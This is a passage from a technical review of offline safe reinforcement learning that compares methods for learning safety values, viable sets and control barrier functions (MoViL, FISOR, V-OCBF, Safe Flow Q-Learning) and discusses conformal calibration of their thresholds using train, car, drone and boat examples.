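Suppose a loaded train is going too fast to stop before a closed barrier, and its controller acts ten times a second. Let the margin h be −0.1 at every step before the collision and 1 at the collision. The true safety value is 1 all the way along, because nothing the controller does can prevent the crash. With γ = 0.99, the discounted recursion gives a different value k steps before the collision:

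V = −0.1 + 1.1 × 0.99ᵏ

One step before the collision, V is 0.989. It is 0.0006 at 238 steps before and −0.0004 at 239. The critic therefore approves the train's state 24 seconds before an unavoidable collision, even if the network fits the recursion perfectly and the log covers everything.

If the margin is −m on the way to a failure and the violation is c, the critic wrongly labels a doomed state safe when the failure is more than ln(1 + c/m) / (−ln γ) steps away. This limit shrinks when safe margins are more negative or violations are smaller, whereas the true value has the right sign however the developer scales h.

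The discounted value is never too high. It is a weighted average of h(s) and max{h(s), V(s′)}, and neither exceeds the true value of s as long as V(s′) does not exceed the true value of s′. Discounting can therefore cause unsafe approvals but no false alarms.

Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 moves the point of approval from 239 steps to about 2,400, but it slows training. Each round of the recursion multiplies the error in the starting guess by γ, so reducing that error a hundredfold takes about 460 rounds at 0.99 and 4,600 at 0.999. *λ-Reachability* describes this as a coupling between training stability and the accuracy of the result.

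The expectile raises V only where the recorded actions differ in risk, typically near the boundary, where some drivers braked in time and others did not. Its conservative bias therefore does not cancel the optimistic bias from discounting. A critic that uses both can label safe states near an obstacle as unsafe and still label the train as safe.

### Keeping the sign while discounting

Several papers from 2026 try to remove the distortion. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, apply the discount to the margin itself. In the sign used here, their recursion for avoiding failure is

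V(s) = max{ h(s), γ × min over a of V(s′) }

A violation k steps ahead now contributes γᵏ times its margin, which is small but positive. For the train, the value 239 steps before the collision is 0.09, and the critic correctly rejects the state. The recursion is also a contraction, so it has only one solution. Such operators are called non-additive because they take a maximum over time, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning takes a sum.

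The weakness is that the value of a state that can't avoid failure shrinks toward 0 as the failure gets further away, and 0 is the exact value of every viable state. For a drone hovering safely at h = −1, for example, the recursion becomes V = max{−1, γV}, and the only solution is 0. At γ = 0.99, a state that will inevitably fail in 1,000 steps has the value 0.00004. A network would have to tell these two values apart, and Wang and Zhang argue that small fitting errors can make it misclassify such states.

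El-Hajj and colleagues test their recursion on the Dubins car and find that the learned boundary agrees with a reference solution. They compute each training target by simulating every steering option with the car's known equations, which is not possible with only a fixed dataset. They also leave open whether the recursion still converges when a neural network approximates the value.

*λ-Reachability* trains on several recorded steps at a time. Its target is the largest margin over a random number of steps n, which averages 100 at λ = 0.99. With probability δⁿ, the target also includes the network's estimate at the state where the n steps end. The recursion is a contraction for any constant δ below 1, and the error disappears as λ approaches 1, so contraction and accuracy no longer depend on the same parameter. However, the result is the value of one given policy. Trained on a log of many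 drivers, it would estimate the danger of continuing to drive as they did, and a state that is dangerous under their driving can still be viable.

Rao and colleagues keep the discounted safety value in an operator they also use to learn the task, and they recover the safe set only as γ approaches 1.

A fixed horizon removes the need for a discount. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) lengthens the horizon in stages up to a limit and passes the exact value backward from one stage to the next. Wang and Zhang's monotone viability learning (MoViL) applies the same idea to logged data but learns sets of states instead of values.

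### Safe for one step, then for two

Let K₀ be the set of states that are not violations, and let Kₖ₊₁ be the set of states in Kₖ from which some action leads to a state in Kₖ. Kₖ is the set of states from which the system can stay safe for the next k steps, and each set lies inside the one before. Wang and Zhang prove that, if the actions form a closed and bounded set and the dynamics are continuous, the states that belong to every Kₖ are exactly the viable set.

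With a top speed of 3, the braking car illustrates the rounds. At three metres from the wall and speed 3, braking takes the car to (1,2), which is not yet a crash, so (3,3) belongs to K₁. But (1,2) does not, since the car hits the wall from there even if it brakes. The second round therefore removes (3,3), which has no successor in K₁. It keeps (4,3), because braking leads to (2,2), from which the car can stop. After two rounds the set no longer changes, and it is the viable set.

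A state either belongs to K_k or it doesn't, so the training labels are 0 and 1 in every round, and the signal does not weaken with distance from failure. In the train example, round 239 removes the state 239 steps before the collision as clearly as round 1 removes the last state before it.

However, the program has to reach round 239. Wang and Zhang cap their benchmark experiments at between 20 and 100 rounds, so their method would approve the train at 239 steps too. The program can stop before the cap if the approved share of some held-back states has settled. On the Dubins car, this means the share varies by no more than half a percentage point over eight successive rounds, five times in a row. A set that loses 0.05 percentage points per round passes this test, although another 100 rounds would remove 5 points. The cap probably does little harm on the benchmark tasks, where a vehicle can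 stop or turn within far fewer than 100 steps.

A label of 0 also doesn't indicate how bad a violation is, as a margin would, so the sets can't be used to choose the least harmful action in a state where violation is unavoidable.

### Learning the sets from a log

A log contains only some of the possible actions, so the program cannot check every action to see whether one leads back into the set. Instead, in round k, it labels each recorded transition 1 if the transition involves no violation and ends in a state from the previous set, and 0 otherwise. It then estimates p, the probability that an action the recorded operators took in state s is labeled 1. If the dynamics are deterministic, any p above zero shows that a safe action exists.

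A network H then learns to predict the label from the state alone, by minimising

−[ τ × Y × ln H(s) + (1 − τ) × (1 − Y) × ln(1 − H(s)) ]

where Y is the label. This is the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction (cross-entropy), with lopsided weights like those of FISOR's expectile. Wang and Zhang set τ to 0.995, so a record with label 1 counts 199 times as much as a record with label 0. The best possible output is no longer p itself but

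τp / (τp + (1 − τ)(1 − p))

For p = 0.1 this is 0.96, and for p = 0.01 it is 0.67. The weights emphasize rare safe actions in training, which an unweighted fit might smooth away.

Calibration undoes the inflation by converting the output to log-odds, ln(H / (1 − H)), and subtracting ln 199, which turns 0.96 back into 0.1. It also adds a small correction, fitted to trajectories that the network did not train on. The result estimates p, and the state stays in the set if this estimate is at least p_min, a threshold that Wang and Zhang set to 0.1. The weight τ now affects only how the network learns, and p_min alone sets how common a safe action must be.

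In the earlier example, a fifth of the drivers acted safely in each of two successive states, A and then B, but FISOR rejected A because the expectile's conservatism compounded. In monotone viability learning, B has p = 0.2 and stays in the set with label 1. A therefore also has p = 0.2 and stays, as would a third such state before it.

### Why a removed state cannot return

Each round keeps a subset of the previous set, so if the network underestimates p once, the state is permanently removed. The error can also spread to earlier states. Suppose the only safe action that drivers took in A leads to B, and round 5 wrongly removes B. In round 6 the label of that action in A becomes 0, so A can drop out as well, and in round 7 so can the state before A. By round 20, one mistake could have removed a chain of 15 earlier states. A doomed state that wrongly stays does less damage, because the next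 round tests it again.

Wang and Zhang guard against wrong removals by setting p_min low and by protecting states with recorded evidence of safety. If a recorded trajectory continues from a state for at least k steps without a violation, that state stays in the set through round k, whatever the network estimates. If one driver in twenty braked in time and then drove on safely for 60 steps, the threshold of 0.1 would reject the state where that driver braked, but the recording protects it for 60 rounds. States near the end of a recording get less protection. A state five steps before the end loses it after round 5, even if the driver was in no danger.

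When the dynamics are random, the safeguard can protect a state from which the system survived only by luck. For example, a driver who brakes on ice and happens to stop shows that stopping is possible, but this is not enough to call the state safe.

### The coverage theorem

Wang and Zhang assume deterministic transitions, along with the closed action set and continuous dynamics introduced earlier. They prove that the learned sets then contain every state that the log supports well and no state from which failure within k steps is unavoidable.

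They then take any set C of violation-free states in which the recorded operators, at every state, had a probability of at least α of acting so that the system stayed in C without a violation. They also assume that, in every round and at every state still in the learned set, the estimate of p is at most ε₋ too low and at most ε₊ too high. If

ε₊ < p_min ≤ α − ε₋

then, for every k, the learned set contains C and lies inside K_k. As k grows, it settles between C and the viable set.

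Suppose α = 0.3 and both errors are at most 0.05. A state with no safe action has p = 0, but its estimate can reach 0.05, so p_min must be above 0.05 to exclude it. A state in C has p of at least 0.3, but its estimate can fall to 0.25, so p_min must be at most 0.25 to keep it. Any threshold between these limits works, including 0.1. If the errors can reach 0.15, no threshold works, because it would have to be both above 0.15 and at most 0.15. No threshold works with errors of 0.05 either if only a tenth of the recorded actions keep the car in C.

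The condition on α applies to one step at a time. If operators stay in C with probability 0.3 at each step, the chance that an operator stays there for 20 consecutive steps is about 3 in 100 billion. The theorem still covers the starting state, because the recursion can join safe actions from different trajectories.

The assumption about errors is the hardest to check because it covers every state still in the learned set, including states unlike any in the log, and a developer can measure the network's error only where there is data. In each round, the calibration adds the same correction to all states, which can fix the average error while leaving the estimate too high for some states and too low for others. If the log contains no safe action for a viable state, the method can reject that state without contradicting the theorem, which is consistent with the example of the dry and oily roads.

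The method also depends on deterministic dynamics. If every action in a state works 30 per cent of the time and otherwise leads to a crash, the method keeps the state. This is because p = 0.3, the same value as when 30 per cent of the actions always work and the rest never do.

### From approved states to approved actions

A controller has to judge actions, so after the last round the program trains two more networks to predict the label from the state and action together. It certifies an action if the lower of their two outputs is at least 0.99. An action that works 30 per cent of the time fails this check, which makes up for some of the trouble with chance. However, the two networks learn only from recorded actions, without a penalty on others, so their outputs for unusual actions are extrapolations. The only precaution is using the lower output.

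To build the policy, Wang and Zhang discard trajectories with a total cost above 10, keep the 20% of the rest with the highest reward, and train a network to imitate them. At each step, the controller computes the network's average action and executes it if it passes the check. Otherwise, it adds nine random variations of that action and chooses whichever of the ten has the lowest estimated future cost.

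That estimate comes from an ordinary cost critic, which predicts the cost of taking an action and then following the behaviour policy, with a discount factor of 0.95 per step. A violation 20 steps ahead therefore counts about a third as much as an immediate one. Because the fallback does not check the ten variations against the safety networks, it can execute one that would fail certification even when another would pass.

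### The Dubins car against a numerical reference

Wang and Zhang tested the sets on a Dubins car that moves at speed 1, turns at up to 1 radian per time unit and must avoid a disc of radius 0.8. They computed a reference solution on a grid of 331,240 points and compared three methods with it at 60,000 test states, half of them concentrated around the disc. MoViL and FISOR learned from the same 200,000 transitions, with steering chosen at random or at its limits. The third method, fitted value iteration with El-Hajj and colleagues' recursion, used the car's equations.

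| Method | Unsafe approvals, share of doomed states | False alarms, share of safe states | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 seconds |
| FISOR | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 seconds |
| Solver that knows the dynamics | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 seconds |

MoViL learns only from a log, yet it comes about as close to the reference as the solver that uses the equations, and it takes about a 65th of the time. The solver's time reflects its original training schedule, which Wang and Zhang did not shorten. The gap between the two in unsafe approvals is small compared with the variation across MoViL's three training runs (standard deviation 0.28 points).

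Judging by the overlap scores Wang and Zhang also report, roughly one test state in eleven was doomed. On that estimate, MoViL approved about 20 doomed states and rejected about 340 safe ones, while FISOR approved no doomed states and rejected about 3,000 safe ones. FISOR would still be the better choice for a designer who considers approving one doomed state worse than rejecting about 120 safe ones.

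Wang and Zhang attribute FISOR's false alarms to its zero threshold, which does not exactly match the boundary of the viable set once the value is discounted. But discounting lowers the value, so it would cause unsafe approvals rather than false alarms. The expectile is a more likely cause. Near the boundary, only a hard turn in one direction saves the car, so safe actions make up a small share of the records. The expectile then overestimates the danger, and this error accumulates over successive steps.

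The test is also weak evidence about long horizons. The car's tightest turn has a radius of 1. A car heading straight for the centre of the disc can still escape if it starts to turn 1.5 units away. If it starts slightly later, it hits the disc after about one time unit, or ten steps of 0.1. No doomed state is much more than ten steps from its crash. Consistent with this, MoViL's accuracy levels off at around round 10. A discount of 0.99 has almost no effect over ten steps, so the experiment shows the benefit of avoiding the expectile's compounding more than that of avoiding the discount.

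The data is also nearly ideal, with 200,000 random transitions in a space of only three variables, including the full turns the car needs near the disc.

### Seventeen benchmark tasks

Wang and Zhang used DSRL's eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks and nine MetaDrive tasks, with a cost limit of 10, but left out Safety-Gymnasium. LSPC and GSCO are recent methods that control the policy through a learned code for actions. Each pair of figures is the average normalised reward and cost.

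| Method | Tasks within limit | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 17 | 0.56 / 0.04 | 0.58 / 0.03 |
| GSCO | 17 | 0.52 / 0.07 | 0.42 / 0.15 |
| FISOR | 16 | 0.43 / 0.17 | 0.40 / 0.38 |
| LSPC | 9 | 0.50 / 0.88 | 0.71 / 1.09 |
| CDT | 6 | 0.73 / 1.41 | 0.44 / 1.18 |

MoViL gets a higher reward than FISOR on every task except DroneCircle, where it gets 0.47 against FISOR's 0.60. On eight of the 17 tasks, some other method stays within the cost limit and gets a higher reward than MoViL. On medium roads with sparse traffic, for example, LSPC gets 0.97 and MoViL gets 0.79, but LSPC uses 79 per cent of the permitted cost and MoViL uses 4 per cent.

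MoViL's highest cost is 0.11, on CarCircle, which is about one unit of cost per episode. Under the stricter limit of 5 it would still be only 0.22, so the doubts about which limits apply to the other methods' figures hardly affect MoViL's own safety record. MoViL still commits some violations, and its average cost is above zero on 12 of the 17 tasks.

Much of the reward comes from the choice of trajectories to imitate. On the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, the imitator without a safety check has the highest reward of the three versions that Wang and Zhang compare, at a cost close to the limit. Adding the check removes most of that cost and some of the reward. A version that always picks the action with the lowest estimated cost has lower reward and higher cost than the full method.

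That last result helps to explain why the cost rose and the reward fell when Wang and Zhang removed the protection for recorded safe segments. Removing it can only shrink the sets, and each extra false alarm that results replaces the imitator's action with the fallback's choice. This moves the controller towards the version that always picks the lowest estimated cost, which is safer than the imitator alone but less safe than the full method. Too many false alarms can therefore make this controller more dangerous as well as less useful. Without calibration, the reward is about the same but the cost is higher.

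The threshold p_min has a similar effect at its upper end. On DroneCircle, raising it from 0.005 to 0.2 reduces both cost and reward, but at 0.3 the cost rises again while the reward keeps falling. This matches the theorem's two limits, since a very low threshold can retain nonviable states because of estimation errors, and a very high one removes viable states. On CarCircle, thresholds above 0.1 reduce reward and barely change the cost. On medium roads with dense traffic, the threshold has little effect. Wang and Zhang chose 0.1 as a compromise after running the policies in the simulator.

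Wang and Zhang also trained the viability networks on as little as a quarter of the data, and reward and cost stayed about the same on the three tasks they tried. The imitator and the cost critic still had the full dataset, so the result shows only that the viability networks can be trained on less data. It does not show what happens when the log lacks a whole type of behaviour.

### A log without right turns

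*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) tests this on a similar car. The car moves at 1 metre per second in a square 2 metres wide, with a disc of radius 0.5 metres in the middle. At each step it turns left, goes straight or turns right. The critic's only inputs are a camera image and the car's heading. Nakamura and colleagues first train a world model, a network that predicts what follows each action, on 2,000 recorded trajectories of random steering. They then learn a discounted safety value, with γ = 0.9999, from the model's predictions.

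When the log contains all three actions, the critic agrees closely with an exact grid solution. It classifies about 1.4 per cent of the doomed states as safe and about 2.7 per cent of the safe states as doomed. For a critic given the true position and equations, the corresponding rates are 5 and 1 per cent.

Nakamura and colleagues then trained the world model on data in which the car only went straight or turned left. The resulting critic rejects states from which the car has to turn right to avoid the disc. They map the rejected region but give no error rates, though the car's geometry gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Suppose the car's straight course would pass 0.4 metres to the right of the disc's centre. If the car can turn right, it can wait to turn until it is half a metre short of the centre, measured along its course. If it can only turn left, it would have to start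 turning 1.24 metres short, which is outside the square. Every state on that approach is then rejected, including those half a metre before the last point at which a right turn would avoid the disc.

The missing action led to false alarms in this experiment, as it does for a critic that uses only recorded actions. A world model can also cause the opposite error: if it had predicted that a right turn was sharper than it really is, the critic would have classified some states as safe even though the car crashes from them. An engineer who knew that the car steers equally well in both directions could mirror the logged left turns to recover the missing right turns, but that knowledge would have to come from outside the data.

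## A barrier learned without a dynamics model, and a threshold set afterwards

The conservative barrier uses a learned dynamics model in training, to predict where unrecorded actions lead. The filter uses the model again when it runs, to predict how each action will change the barrier, so a modelling error can corrupt both the barrier and the filter. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for a model in training. Its value-guided offline control barrier function learns from recorded transitions alone, and needs a dynamics model only when the filter chooses an action.

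### Barrier targets from recorded transitions

A barrier condition limits how fast B may rise, and working out that rate normally takes equations of motion. Tayal and colleagues replace the rate with the change in B between two consecutive states. Their starting condition then becomes

B(s) = max{ h(s), min over a of B(s′) }

which is the recursion for the safety value. A safety value can serve as a barrier because, from any viable state, the safest action never makes it rise, and the filter's condition Ḃ ≤ −kB allows every action that does not make B rise. The recursion also carries danger backwards through the log, so a doomed state does not count as safe just because it has not failed yet, as it can in a barrier trained on labels.

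Tayal and colleagues drop the minimum and take s′ from the dataset to avoid evaluating unrecorded actions. With the usual discount, the target for each transition is FISOR's target for Q, with B(s′) in place of V(s′).

An ordinary least-squares fit would give the average target. Suppose half the recorded drivers in some state braked, with a target of −1, and half coasted, with a target of 2. The average is 0.5, so the barrier rejects a state from which braking is safe. Tayal and colleagues call this the behaviour-induced barrier, because it measures how the recorded drivers fare on average if they keep driving as before. An expectile fit with τ = 0.9 gives −0.7 for the same records, so the state is approved. The approved set grows because the fit gives more weight to the best recorded outcomes, as in FISOR.

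FISOR, however, fits its expectile to a separate network Q(s,a), while V-OCBF has only one network. The difference matters when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose every driver in a state brakes on ice, and 30 per cent stop (−1) while 70 per cent crash (+1). FISOR's Q averages the outcomes of the same action to 0.4, so FISOR rejects the state. V-OCBF's expectile gives the lucky stops extra weight, as if they came from better driving. Its value is −0.59, so V-OCBF approves the state. Tayal and colleagues warn that a τ close to 1 can overfit to lucky outcomes, but any τ above one half gives them some extra weight.

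### The model inside the filter

To solve its quadratic program, the filter needs the rate at which B changes under each action, ∇B·(f + gu). Tayal and colleagues estimate f and g by fitting two networks to the recorded transitions. If the barrier and these rates were exact, every action that passed the filter would keep the system in the approved set at the next step, and so at every later step. They claim this one-step guarantee only for the ideal case, and say that approximation error, limited data and model error can break it.

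Model error can carry the drone that must stay one metre from a wall into the failure set. With k = 0.5, the filter limits its speed towards the wall to 0.5(d − 1). Suppose a wind that is not in the model adds 0.2 metres per second towards the wall. If the controller keeps pushing forward, the drone drifts in until the filter commands it to back away at 0.2 metres per second. That happens at d = 0.6, which is 40 centimetres inside the failure set.

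The same happens on a smaller scale in a simulated car, where Tayal and colleagues could compare the learned model with the true equations. They also stopped training the model early to make it worse.

| Model used by the filter | Prediction error | Safe episodes | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 0 | 99.52% | 0.48% |
| Fully trained | 0.015 | 98.28% | 1.72% |
| Half the training | 0.029 | 97.03% | 2.97% |
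| A quarter of the training | 0.045 | 96.32% | 3.68% |

With the fully trained model, about three and a half times as many episodes are unsafe as with the true equations, though Tayal and colleagues describe the loss of safety as modest. When they also used the learned model to train the barrier, 5.36 per cent of episodes were unsafe, which supports their decision to train it without the model.

They also added random noise of up to 20 per cent of the steering range to the filter's output, and safety fell only from 98.28 to 97.94 per cent. This is weak evidence about model error. The car acts a hundred times a second, so independent errors largely cancel and would turn the car by only about one degree after one second. An error in the model can push the car the same way at every step, as wind does.

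If no permitted action satisfies the constraint, the filter adds a slack term that allows a violation but penalizes it heavily. Tayal and colleagues report that the slack stayed close to zero in their experiments.

### Results on a car, a boat and five walking or swimming bodies

The car moves at 0.6 units per second in a square 2 units wide and turns at up to 1 radian per second. It must avoid a disc of radius 0.2 in the middle of the square. The log comes from random steering. In the table below, every barrier filters the same controller, which imitates the log. BEAR-Lag, like COptiDICE, is an offline method that limits total cost. The last column gives the share of random starting states from which the car stayed safe.

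| Method | Safe episodes | Reward | Safe starting states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, no filter | 48.9% | 20.5 | 42.5% |
| BEAR-Lag | 65.1% | 13.9 | 58.2% |
| COptiDICE | 68.9% | 15.3 | 62.3% |
| Plain barrier | 92.5% | 44.6 | 81.9% |
| In-distribution barrier | 92.9% | 48.2 | 83.3% |
| Conservative barrier | 93.6% | 49.7 | 90.9% |
| FISOR | 95.8% | 52.3 | 90.1% |
| V-OCBF | 98.3% | 54.9 | 92.6% |

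V-OCBF had about a quarter as many unsafe episodes as the conservative barrier and fewer than half as many as FISOR, in runs of 500 episodes for each of five random seeds.

In the second task, a boat in a river must steer around two obstacles. The current reaches 2 units per second in the middle, but the boat's own speed is at most 1. Near the middle it cannot hold its position, so it has to move sideways well before it reaches an obstacle. V-OCBF stayed safe in 97.6 per cent of episodes, compared with 88.4 for a plain barrier, 87.9 for COptiDICE, 85.8 for FISOR and 54.1 for CPQ. Tayal and colleagues did not run the conservative or in-distribution barriers on this task.

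The paper reports the lowest violation rates for V-OCBF on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks with speed limits. It gives separate figures for the effect of τ on three of these tasks and on the car.

| τ | Car: safe episodes | Ant: reward / cost | Half-cheetah: reward / cost | Hopper: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96.5% | 565 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 97 / 0 |
| 0.7 | 96.9% | 640 / 0 | 181 / 0 | 127 / 0 |
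| 0.9 | 97.7% | 792 / 0 | 680 / 0 | 770 / 0 |
| 0.99 | 98.3% | 735 / 0.02 | 583 / 0.05 | 527 / 0.27 |

With τ = 0.5, the hopper never breaks its limit but earns an eighth of the reward it gets with 0.9. With 0.99, it earns less than with 0.9 and violates the limit, which fits the warning about lucky outcomes. Tayal and colleagues say they used 0.9 for their main experiments, but the car's main result of 98.28 per cent matches the row for 0.99. The car's result with 0.9, 97.7 per cent, would still beat FISOR's.

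On the car, a higher τ enlarges the approved set and also makes driving safer. One likely reason is that when the filter wrongly rejects a state, it must still pick an action, and it does so using the slope of a distorted barrier. Like FASP's threshold, τ was chosen by running the controllers in the simulator.

### Do conservative barriers understate the safe region?

Tayal and colleagues argue that the conservative penalty often produces barriers that substantially underestimate the true safe region. Their car experiment is the best place to check this, because the viable set can be calculated from the car's tightest turn. That turn has a radius of 0.6, so a car heading straight for the disc's centre must start to turn at least 0.53 units away. Extending the calculation to all positions and headings puts about 5 per cent of states in the disc or on an unavoidable course into it. A perfect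 controller would therefore stay safe from about 95 per cent of starting states, if leaving the square does not count as failure. V-OCBF reaches 92.6 per cent, about two points short, and the conservative barrier reaches 90.9, about four points short. The plain barrier without a penalty falls 13 points short.

Even the four missing points are poor evidence of excess caution. Tayal and colleagues measured these percentages by running the filtered car from over 100,000 random states and checking whether it stayed safe. False alarms make the car turn away unnecessarily, but that need not cause a collision. The missing points are states from which the filtered car crashed, usually because of unsafe approvals or bad corrections.

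Tabbara and Sibai's own results do not show a large loss either. In the navigation task with positions as input, the controller that heads for the goal succeeded in 91.0 per cent of runs with the conservative barrier and 91.6 per cent with the plain one. With camera images, the rates were 58 per cent and 34 per cent respectively, though false alarms may have lowered the conservative barrier's rate. Neither paper counts how many safe states the conservative barrier rejects, although the car is simple enough for an exact comparison.

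V-OCBF's own approved set is probably too large in places, because it uses γ = 0.99 with steps of a hundredth of a second. A car heading straight for the centre from 0.45 units away will go 0.05 units into the disc about 64 steps later, even if it turns as hard as it can, so its true safety value is 0.05. Discounting reduces the weight of that worst moment to about 0.53. The exact solution of the discounted recursion is then at most −0.017, so a perfectly trained barrier approves a state from which the car cannot avoid the disc, as in the train example.

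### Safe Flow Q-Learning

Tayal and colleagues describe V-OCBF as uncertified and name conformal prediction, which sets error margins from held-out examples, as a next step. *Safe Flow Q-Learning* (Tayal, Tayal and Prakash, 2026), by three of the same group, trains a policy with a safety critic and then uses conformal prediction to adjust the critic's approval threshold. It needs no dynamics model in training or at run time.

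The critic is close to FISOR's, with an expectile fit over recorded actions, but the target for Q(s,a) is max{h(s), γV(s′)}. El-Hajj and colleagues use the same form, which gives every viable state an exact value of 0. The policy's training treats an action as safe only if its Q is below 0, so under the printed formula, no action would count as safe with a perfectly trained critic, and the policy would only imitate the recorded actions. Since the policy does better than that in experiments, the trained values must fall below 0 in practice. Fitting errors, recordings that end early, or code that differs from the printed formula could explain this. The method section also combines two critics by taking the higher, more cautious estimate, but the implementation notes give the lower one.

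The policy comes from flow matching, which trains a network to carry random noise to a recorded action along a straight path. If the noise is 0.2 and the action 0.8, the path passes through 0.5 halfway, and the network learns to move at a speed of 0.6 there. Generating an action this way takes several small steps. A second network, the student, learns to jump from the noise to the final action in one pass. Its training has two further goals, and only one applies at a time:

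- if Q(s,â) < 0 for the action â that it proposes, raise the estimated reward of â
- otherwise, lower Q(s,â)

A third term always pulls the student towards the first network's output. FISOR sorts recorded actions, but this rule evaluates actions that the student generates, so the critic's estimates for unrecorded actions matter again. Only the third term, by pulling the student towards the recorded actions, protects against a wrong estimate.

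On a version of the boat task, Tayal and colleagues report no violations in 500 episodes, which is consistent with a true violation rate of up to 0.6 per cent. They also report the lowest costs on all five speed-limit tasks. FISOR needed 16 candidate actions per step to reach a similar safety rate on the boat task, while the student needs one. The student takes 0.14 seconds to compute an episode, compared with 0.33 for FISOR, but 128 seconds to train, compared with 113.

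### Conformal calibration

A learned critic makes errors, so a threshold of zero may approve states from which the policy fails. Conformal calibration measures those errors on examples that played no part in training. Suppose a developer runs the policy from nine such states and notes how much worse the worst margin was than the critic predicted:

−0.5, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9

If a tenth state comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It has an 80 per cent chance of being no larger than the eighth smallest of the nine errors, which is 0.4. The developer therefore approves a state only if V(s) ≤ −0.4. An approved state can fail only if its error exceeds 0.4, so at most one new state in five is both approved and unsafe. The threshold for a 90 per cent guarantee is −0.9. A 95 per cent guarantee needs at least 19 states,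 because with nine there is a 10 per cent chance that the new error is larger than all of them.

The calculation works for any critic, because a bad critic gets a stricter threshold. It assumes that the calibration states and the new state are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability.

The one in five refers to all states, including rejected ones. If the critic approves only 30 per cent of states, and all the errors fall among them, two thirds of the approved states could be unsafe. Safe Flow Q-Learning avoids this by sampling only approved states. It draws N of them, counts the k from which the policy fails, and finds the smallest ε for which

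Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N,i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i states from N. With confidence 1 − β, at most a share ε of the approved states is unsafe under this policy. If k = 0, this is the calculation already used for braking records without a failure, and 300 states give ε = 1 per cent at β = 0.05. Two failures raise it to about 2.1. If ε is too large, the algorithm lowers the threshold and checks again.

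The resulting threshold was 0 for the boat, half-cheetah, ant and swimmer, −0.07 for the hopper and −0.04 for the walker. Tayal and colleagues take the zeros as a sign that the critic's boundary is already accurate.

The theorem needs two corrections. First, its last line bounds the chance that the learned value V(s) is below zero, but states sampled below a negative threshold meet that condition by definition. The useful statement, about the policy's actual value, comes one step earlier in the proof. Second, the theorem assumes samples drawn for the threshold it certifies, but the algorithm samples states once, for a threshold of zero, and reuses them for every stricter threshold.

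### Whose behaviour the guarantee covers

Counting failures during calibration requires knowing what happens when the trained policy acts from each sampled state. Tayal and colleagues describe this as the policy's rollout cost, but they also refer to held-out calibration data, and they don't specify how to get the policy's true value, which their algorithm takes as an input. What the guarantee means depends on where these values come from.

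If the developer runs the policy from each state, the count is valid, but the method is no longer offline. That matters little in a simulator, but on a real system some runs would start near the boundary, where the policy may well crash.

If the outcomes come from held-out trajectories, the calibration stays offline but, like the limit from 300 crash-free drives, applies only to the recorded operators. The held-out recordings cannot show what would happen if a new policy coasted where every operator braked. The new policy would also visit different states, in different proportions, so its states are not exchangeable with the recorded ones.

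A third option is to use a learned estimate of the new policy's value. This needs no new runs, but the count depends on an estimate that can be wrong in the same places as the critic.

Recorded outcomes can certify a narrower claim when a filter responds to danger by handing control back to the recorded operator, because the log shows how that operator fared from similar states. The handovers must still happen in the kinds of states that the log contains, a condition that may fail if a more aggressive policy reaches the boundary faster or from another direction.

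### Collecting labels after training

Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn*, accept the need for new runs and try to reduce their number. Their example, with 12 state variables in all, is a simulated drone that has to overtake another drone on the way to a gate. The method starts from a learned reach-avoid value and its policy. It picks the state closest to the estimated boundary, where a mistake is most likely, runs the policy from there for 30 steps and records the result. It then refits the value and repeats until the estimated error is low enough at every remaining candidate state.

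Each state is chosen using earlier results, so the chosen states are not exchangeable. Deglurkar and colleagues therefore calibrate the estimated error on a second, randomly drawn set of labelled states. Their theorem bounds the chance that the final value has the wrong sign at a random new state. The bound is about 10 per cent when only two of the 12 variables vary and 21 per cent when four do. Most of each bound is an allowance for conformal error that the developer sets in advance (8 and 20 percentage points), so choosing the states better could hardly lower it.

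In the two-variable case, the method uses 112 calibration runs, 40 initial runs and at most 70 chosen ones. Lin and Bansal's older approach, which only shifts the threshold of the learned value, got a bound as low as 0.3 per cent, but it used more runs and its bound covers only unsafe approvals. Deglurkar and colleagues' bound also covers false alarms. Shifting a threshold also cannot correct a critic that ranks states in the wrong order, just as no penalty could separate braking from coasting in the toy car. In a part of the state space rare in training, the learned boundary had the wrong shape, and refitting could change that shape.

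The bound applies to states drawn uniformly from the chosen slice. A racing drone visits some of those states far more often than others, so its failure rate in use could be higher or lower.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust the threshold while the system operates. Their filter runs the task policy as long as its action looks safe, and otherwise switches to the safest action it can find using the critic. After each step, it compares the critic's prediction with an updated estimate based on the next state. Ignoring small terms due to the discount, the filter accepts an action only when Q(s,a) ≤ −(ε + q), where ε is a fixed margin and q is a high quantile of the critic's past underestimates.

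The level of that quantile, 1 − α_t, changes with each result:

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − miss)

Here α is the error rate the developer will tolerate, λ sets how fast the filter reacts, and miss is 1 if the latest underestimate exceeded q and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers α_t by 0.045, which makes the filter stricter, and each step without a miss raises it by 0.005, so nine such steps offset one miss. The long-run share of misses approaches α even if conditions change, so exchangeability is unnecessary. When α_t gets close to zero, q becomes infinite and the filter switches to the safest action, so no miss can occur. With these settings and α_t starting at 0.1, this limits misses to at most 12 in the first 100 steps and 102 in the first 1,000.

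In tests on a car steered from camera images and on a Safety-Gymnasium task, Huriot and colleagues report fewer violations than with a fixed threshold, especially in conditions unlike the training data. They call their guarantee soft because it limits how often the critic's next estimate is worse than expected. A critic that is consistently wrong produces no such misses. On the oily road, it would rate braking at (2,2) as safe, and the first miss would come when the car skidded into the wall.

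## Adding a goal, a cost budget or a reward target to the safety value

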